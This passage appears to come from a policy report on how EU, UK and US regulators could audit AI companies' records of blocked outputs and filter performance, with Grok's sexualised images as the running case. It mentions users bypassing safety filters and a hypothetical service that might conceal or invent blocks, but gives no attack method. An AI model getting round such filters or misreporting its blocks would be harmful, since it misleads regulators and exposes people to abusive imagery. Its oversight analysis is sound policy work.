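These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, citing late technical standards as one reason. It did not change what the logging duties require.

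The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Providers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce the risks their models pose to society. Many of them have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way of showing that they comply. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter names filters on a model's inputs and outputs as possible safeguards, and usually calls for tests by independent evaluators. Those tests can measure how well a filter withstands attacks. But the code doesn't require companies to log each block, so the evaluators couldn't confirm a figure like the example service's 200,000.

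### The AI Office's powers

The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the AI Act together with national authorities on 2 August 2026 (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The July amendment made the Office the only supervisor of most AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and of AI built into very large online platforms. These systems should include ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

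Under the amendment, the Office can

- order a company to give it access to an AI system and explain how the system works,
- order a company to keep any data the Office considers necessary,
- inspect the company's premises in the EU and copy its records,
- appoint independent experts and auditors.

The Office could use these powers to carry out much of the audit that the example service needs. For example, it could order the service to preserve a random sample of its blocks, then send an outside expert to read them. It also has the general powers of a product-safety authority, including acquiring samples under a cover identity. This could plausibly cover opening test accounts that the company doesn't recognise.

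A company may decline to answer the Office's "simple request" for information, but it has to answer a formal decision, and the Office can impose daily penalties until it does. Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover. The example service would break the law if a formal decision required it to report all its harmful releases and it left out the 30,000 images from its unlogged server, but the Office would need other evidence that those images existed.

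The Office's inspectors can enter only premises in the EU, and many AI companies' servers are elsewhere. The inspectors can also work remotely, but the company then controls more of what they see. An order to keep data can't recover conversations whose encryption keys the company has already destroyed.

### The ban on nudification tools

Compliance with one part of EU law now depends directly on whether a company's blocks work. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

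The ban covers apps designed for this purpose. It also covers a general image generator if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them reliably. The Parliament and Council's explanatory text lists refusal training, prompt guardrails and filters among the possible safeguards. Under this text, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, including when users try to bypass the safeguards in foreseeable ways.

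A provider under investigation will therefore want evidence that its filter works, which gives it a reason to keep records of blocks. But the law doesn't say what form the evidence must take, so a company could rely on its own test results. The word "demonstrably" appears only in the explanatory text, which helps courts interpret the ban but isn't binding by itself.

Outside tests could be more useful to the authorities than the company's log. Investigators who repeatedly get a forbidden image from an ordinary account have shown that the outcome is reproducible. They must still show that the safeguards were inadequate, which a log of attempts and outcomes would help them do. The company would have a much better defence if the filter had stopped 9,999 of 10,000 attempts than if it had stopped half.

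The ban is also narrower than the public complaints about Grok. It applies to pictures of exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and excludes partly nude pictures that show neither. Many of the pictures that caused the outcry in January showed women in bikinis or underwear, so a company could allow similar requests without breaking the ban.

Enforcement may be uneven at first. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament were concerned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban. A missing national framework matters most for small nudification apps, since the AI Office supervises most of the large chatbots.

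### A public database of moderation decisions

The Digital Services Act (DSA) already makes online platforms report individual decisions to remove or restrict users' content, and the European Commission publishes the reports in a database. The database is the largest working example of companies reporting their own blocks, but it covers what users post, so it doesn't record a chatbot's refusals.

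Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million entries that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. A considerable share of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies. Some of the problems came from the database's structure, which didn't always suit what the platforms had to report.

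This comparison could expose contradictions, but it couldn't show which of two figures was right, because both came from the same company. The database also doesn't contain the removed posts, so outsiders can't judge whether a platform was right to remove them. A public log of hashed AI outputs would have the same limitation.

Even a very large collection of such entries can fail to show whether platforms changed how they moderate content. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.58 billion decisions from the eight months around the 2024 European Parliament election and found no significant change in moderation. The study could not determine whether the platforms had failed to adapt to the election or the database's format had hidden the changes.

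### The EU's case over Grok

The DSA gives the Commission stronger tools than the database. On 8 January 2026, while Grok was still producing large numbers of sexualised images on X, the Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about the chatbot until the end of 2026. GDN Online reported that this extended an earlier order about X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said the Commission had doubts about X's compliance and needed to be able to get the documents if it asked for them.

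The order required X to keep the records it had, including any logs of refusals by Grok's filters, but it didn't require Grok to start logging refusals. Nobody outside the company can confirm that X kept everything. If X had given an outside witness a hash of the logs in January, the Commission could have detected later changes to them.

On 26 January, the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok, and X has to submit a special risk assessment of the chatbot, according to Bellissens (2026) in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*. The Commission also widened an older investigation of X's recommendation system.

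X should arguably have assessed these risks earlier. Very large platforms have to publish risk assessments every year and pay an independent auditor to check whether they comply with the DSA. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk, although X had built it into the platform. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that the Commission should clarify that platforms can't leave such services out of their risk assessments.

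The investigation was still open on 3 December, and such cases are slow. That day, the Commission announced preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, in proceedings it had opened in April 2024. Meta can now read the file and reply before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The order to keep Grok's records expires at the end of December, so the Commission may have to extend it again.

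Regulators may be unable to use evidence from the DSA case to enforce the new ban on nudification tools. According to the amendment's explanatory text, authorities can use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The Commission might therefore have to demand the same block logs from X twice.

The DSA also gives approved researchers a right to request data from very large platforms to study risks to society. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. In principle, researchers could use this right to request records of Grok's refusals on X, but not records from a chatbot that doesn't belong to a very large platform or search engine.

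### Ofcom's case against X

Ofcom opened its investigation of X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January, but its powers largely don't extend to Grok's own app and website. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that the Act doesn't cover a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot, the chatbot doesn't search several websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. Even when a chatbot is covered, the images it makes without searching the internet generally aren't, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with one another on the service.

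The Act could therefore cover an illegal picture that Grok posted on X but not the same picture delivered privately in Grok's own app. Ofcom concluded that it couldn't investigate the standalone service for creating illegal images, but it could still question xAI about age checks for pornography. It noted that any change to its powers was up to the government and Parliament.

Another British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, could act under data protection law. It opened an investigation of both X and xAI on the same day and is examining whether the companies had appropriate safeguards to stop Grok from making harmful images out of people's personal data, whichever product a person used.

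Where the Online Safety Act does apply, Ofcom can demand information, and companies must answer accurately, completely and on time. It can also make a company demonstrate its systems while officials watch remotely, or make it pay for a report by an outside expert. Ofcom could ask X how many requests Grok refused and have it run the filter on test prompts. In September, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £30,000 for not responding to an information request, on top of £700,000 for having no age checks. If fines for not responding were usually that much smaller, a company with damaging records might prefer to pay one than hand the records over, although the maximum is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

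In October, after X had fixed the fault in its age gates, Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content. It set aside the questions about protecting children from harmful content without making a finding, and may return to them. The remaining case still covers intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material, but it concerns what people could encounter on X, so records of outputs that Grok withheld would only be evidence of X's precautions.

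X also sends Ofcom quarterly reports on how it deals with suspected hate and terror content that users report. Ofcom (2026) announced in October that it had received the first one. According to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*, the figures showed faster reviews, but Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively X takes down illegal content. These reports could include figures on blocked AI outputs, but they would still be the company's own figures unless Ofcom also sampled the records behind them.

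### California, New York and US government contracts

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. Developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train must publish information about each new model, and those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must keep the full text for five years. The law doesn't require logs of blocked outputs or outside audits.

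The law's ban on false statements is more relevant. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models or how it manages them, and each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. If the example service were large enough and invented thousands of blocked requests for biological weapons, the state could try to use this rule. The state probably couldn't use the rule against invented blocks of nude images, because a catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers.

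New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It broadly follows California's approach, but companies have 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a safety incident, and an office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. A blocked output isn't a safety incident, so neither state will learn about blocks from these reports.

The US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, has proposed requiring more detailed record-keeping in its contracts. *Grok Still Makes Deepfakes*, an April 2026 post, gives the most specific description of the proposal, but it promotes the CAP-SRP logging specification, so its criticisms are not impartial. Under draft clause 552.239-7001, AI suppliers would have to summarise a system's intermediate steps, explain which model handled a request and why, report incidents within 72 hours, and preserve logs and other forensic evidence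 for 90 days. The government would own the prompts, outputs and logs.

The post points out that the draft doesn't require hash chains or any other way to detect changed or missing entries. The 90-day rule also appears among the provisions on incidents, so it may not cover routine blocks. Another provision would stop suppliers' systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's own discretionary policies. The contract could therefore improve logging while reducing the number of blocks to log. After objections from the US Chamber of Commerce and others, the agency deferred the clause from its next update of contract terms to a later one.

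### Choosing an auditor

An auditor of blocked outputs must have legal access to the records, the skill to test an AI system and no reason to please the company. No existing type of auditor fully meets all three requirements.

| Auditor | Access | Skill | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| State body | Can compel answers where the law applies | Has to compete with AI companies for experts | Independent of the company, but exposed to political pressure |
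| Paid private firm | Depends on the contract, or on the law that requires the audit | Strong on records and sampling, often weaker on AI | The company usually chooses and pays it |
| Independent institute | Usually needs the company's permission | Often strong on AI, but with few staff | Takes no instructions from the company, but may depend on its goodwill |

The AI Office has the strongest legal powers of any body described here, but the July amendment urges the Commission to give it enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Vergnolle notes that European regulators also face pressure from the US administration to scale back enforcement of the DSA. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has many technical specialists, but it tests companies' models by agreement and can't compel them to hand over logs.

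Private firms have long experience of checking records, as Ernst & Young did for Apple's servers. But a firm that displeases its client may lose the next contract. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The researchers randomly assigned auditors to a randomly selected group of plants, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. False reports that a plant complied with the limits fell by about 80%, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

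The DSA only partly reduces the conflict of interest, because the platform still chooses and pays its auditors. Auditors may not sell the platform certain other services around the time of the audit, accept fees that depend on the result, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

To audit blocks, the AI Office could combine the strengths of all three types by selecting AI experts from an institute and record-checkers from a firm, and giving them access through a formal decision. The amendment lets it appoint outside auditors and recover its costs from a company that is found to have broken the rules. If an audit found nothing wrong, public money or a general fee on AI companies would have to cover the costs.

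### Levels of assurance

An audit report should also state how hard the auditor tried to rule out deception. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, they monitor the company continuously and use methods that should work even if it tries to deceive them.

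A low-level audit of the example service might consist of reading its filtering policy and checking a few hundred blocks that the company had selected. An auditor who drew the sample at random from a committed log could give more assurance. To reach the highest level, the auditor would also need evidence from a source other than the company, such as hashes from a network tap, and a way to look for unlisted servers.

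Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a starting point and the next one as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. This is realistic because some of the tools for the higher levels don't exist yet. But a regulator that accepted an audit at either of these lower levels would need to make clear that the audit had checked the company's records but not whether they were complete.

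### Companies' objections

Companies often object to the cost. Meta, X and TikTok challenged Ofcom's demands for data about their content moderation, but a court ruled that they had failed to show the requests were disproportionately burdensome, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. The cost of verifying blocked outputs depends on the method. Keeping a log and having reviewers read a small sample would cost the example service little, but the service would have a much stronger objection to a law requiring cryptographic proofs for every request. Small companies could reasonably ask for smaller samples or less frequent audits, because the work of setting up a log and an audit doesn't shrink in proportion to their traffic.

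Companies also want to protect their trade secrets. In December 2025, xAI sued California over a different law, arguing that requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data would expose trade secrets. An audit can avoid much of this problem because only the auditor has to see the filter and the records, while the public sees the conclusions. But the public then has to trust the auditor, and a company could use secrecy to hide an embarrassing result. The audit contract should let the auditor publish, without the company's approval, the number of records checked, the number that failed and the number the company couldn't open.

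In the US, companies can also object on constitutional grounds. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that California probably violated X's freedom of speech by requiring it to report how it defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A law that made AI companies publish their blocks by category could face a similar challenge. A confidential audit of claims a company had already chosen to make might be easier to defend, though courts haven't settled this.

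The security objection is harder to answer. If the auditor learns exactly which prompts get past a filter, a leak could help attackers before the company fixes the filter. Auditors can reduce this risk by working in a secure room, as they would with withheld outputs, and by not publishing a weakness until the company has fixed it.
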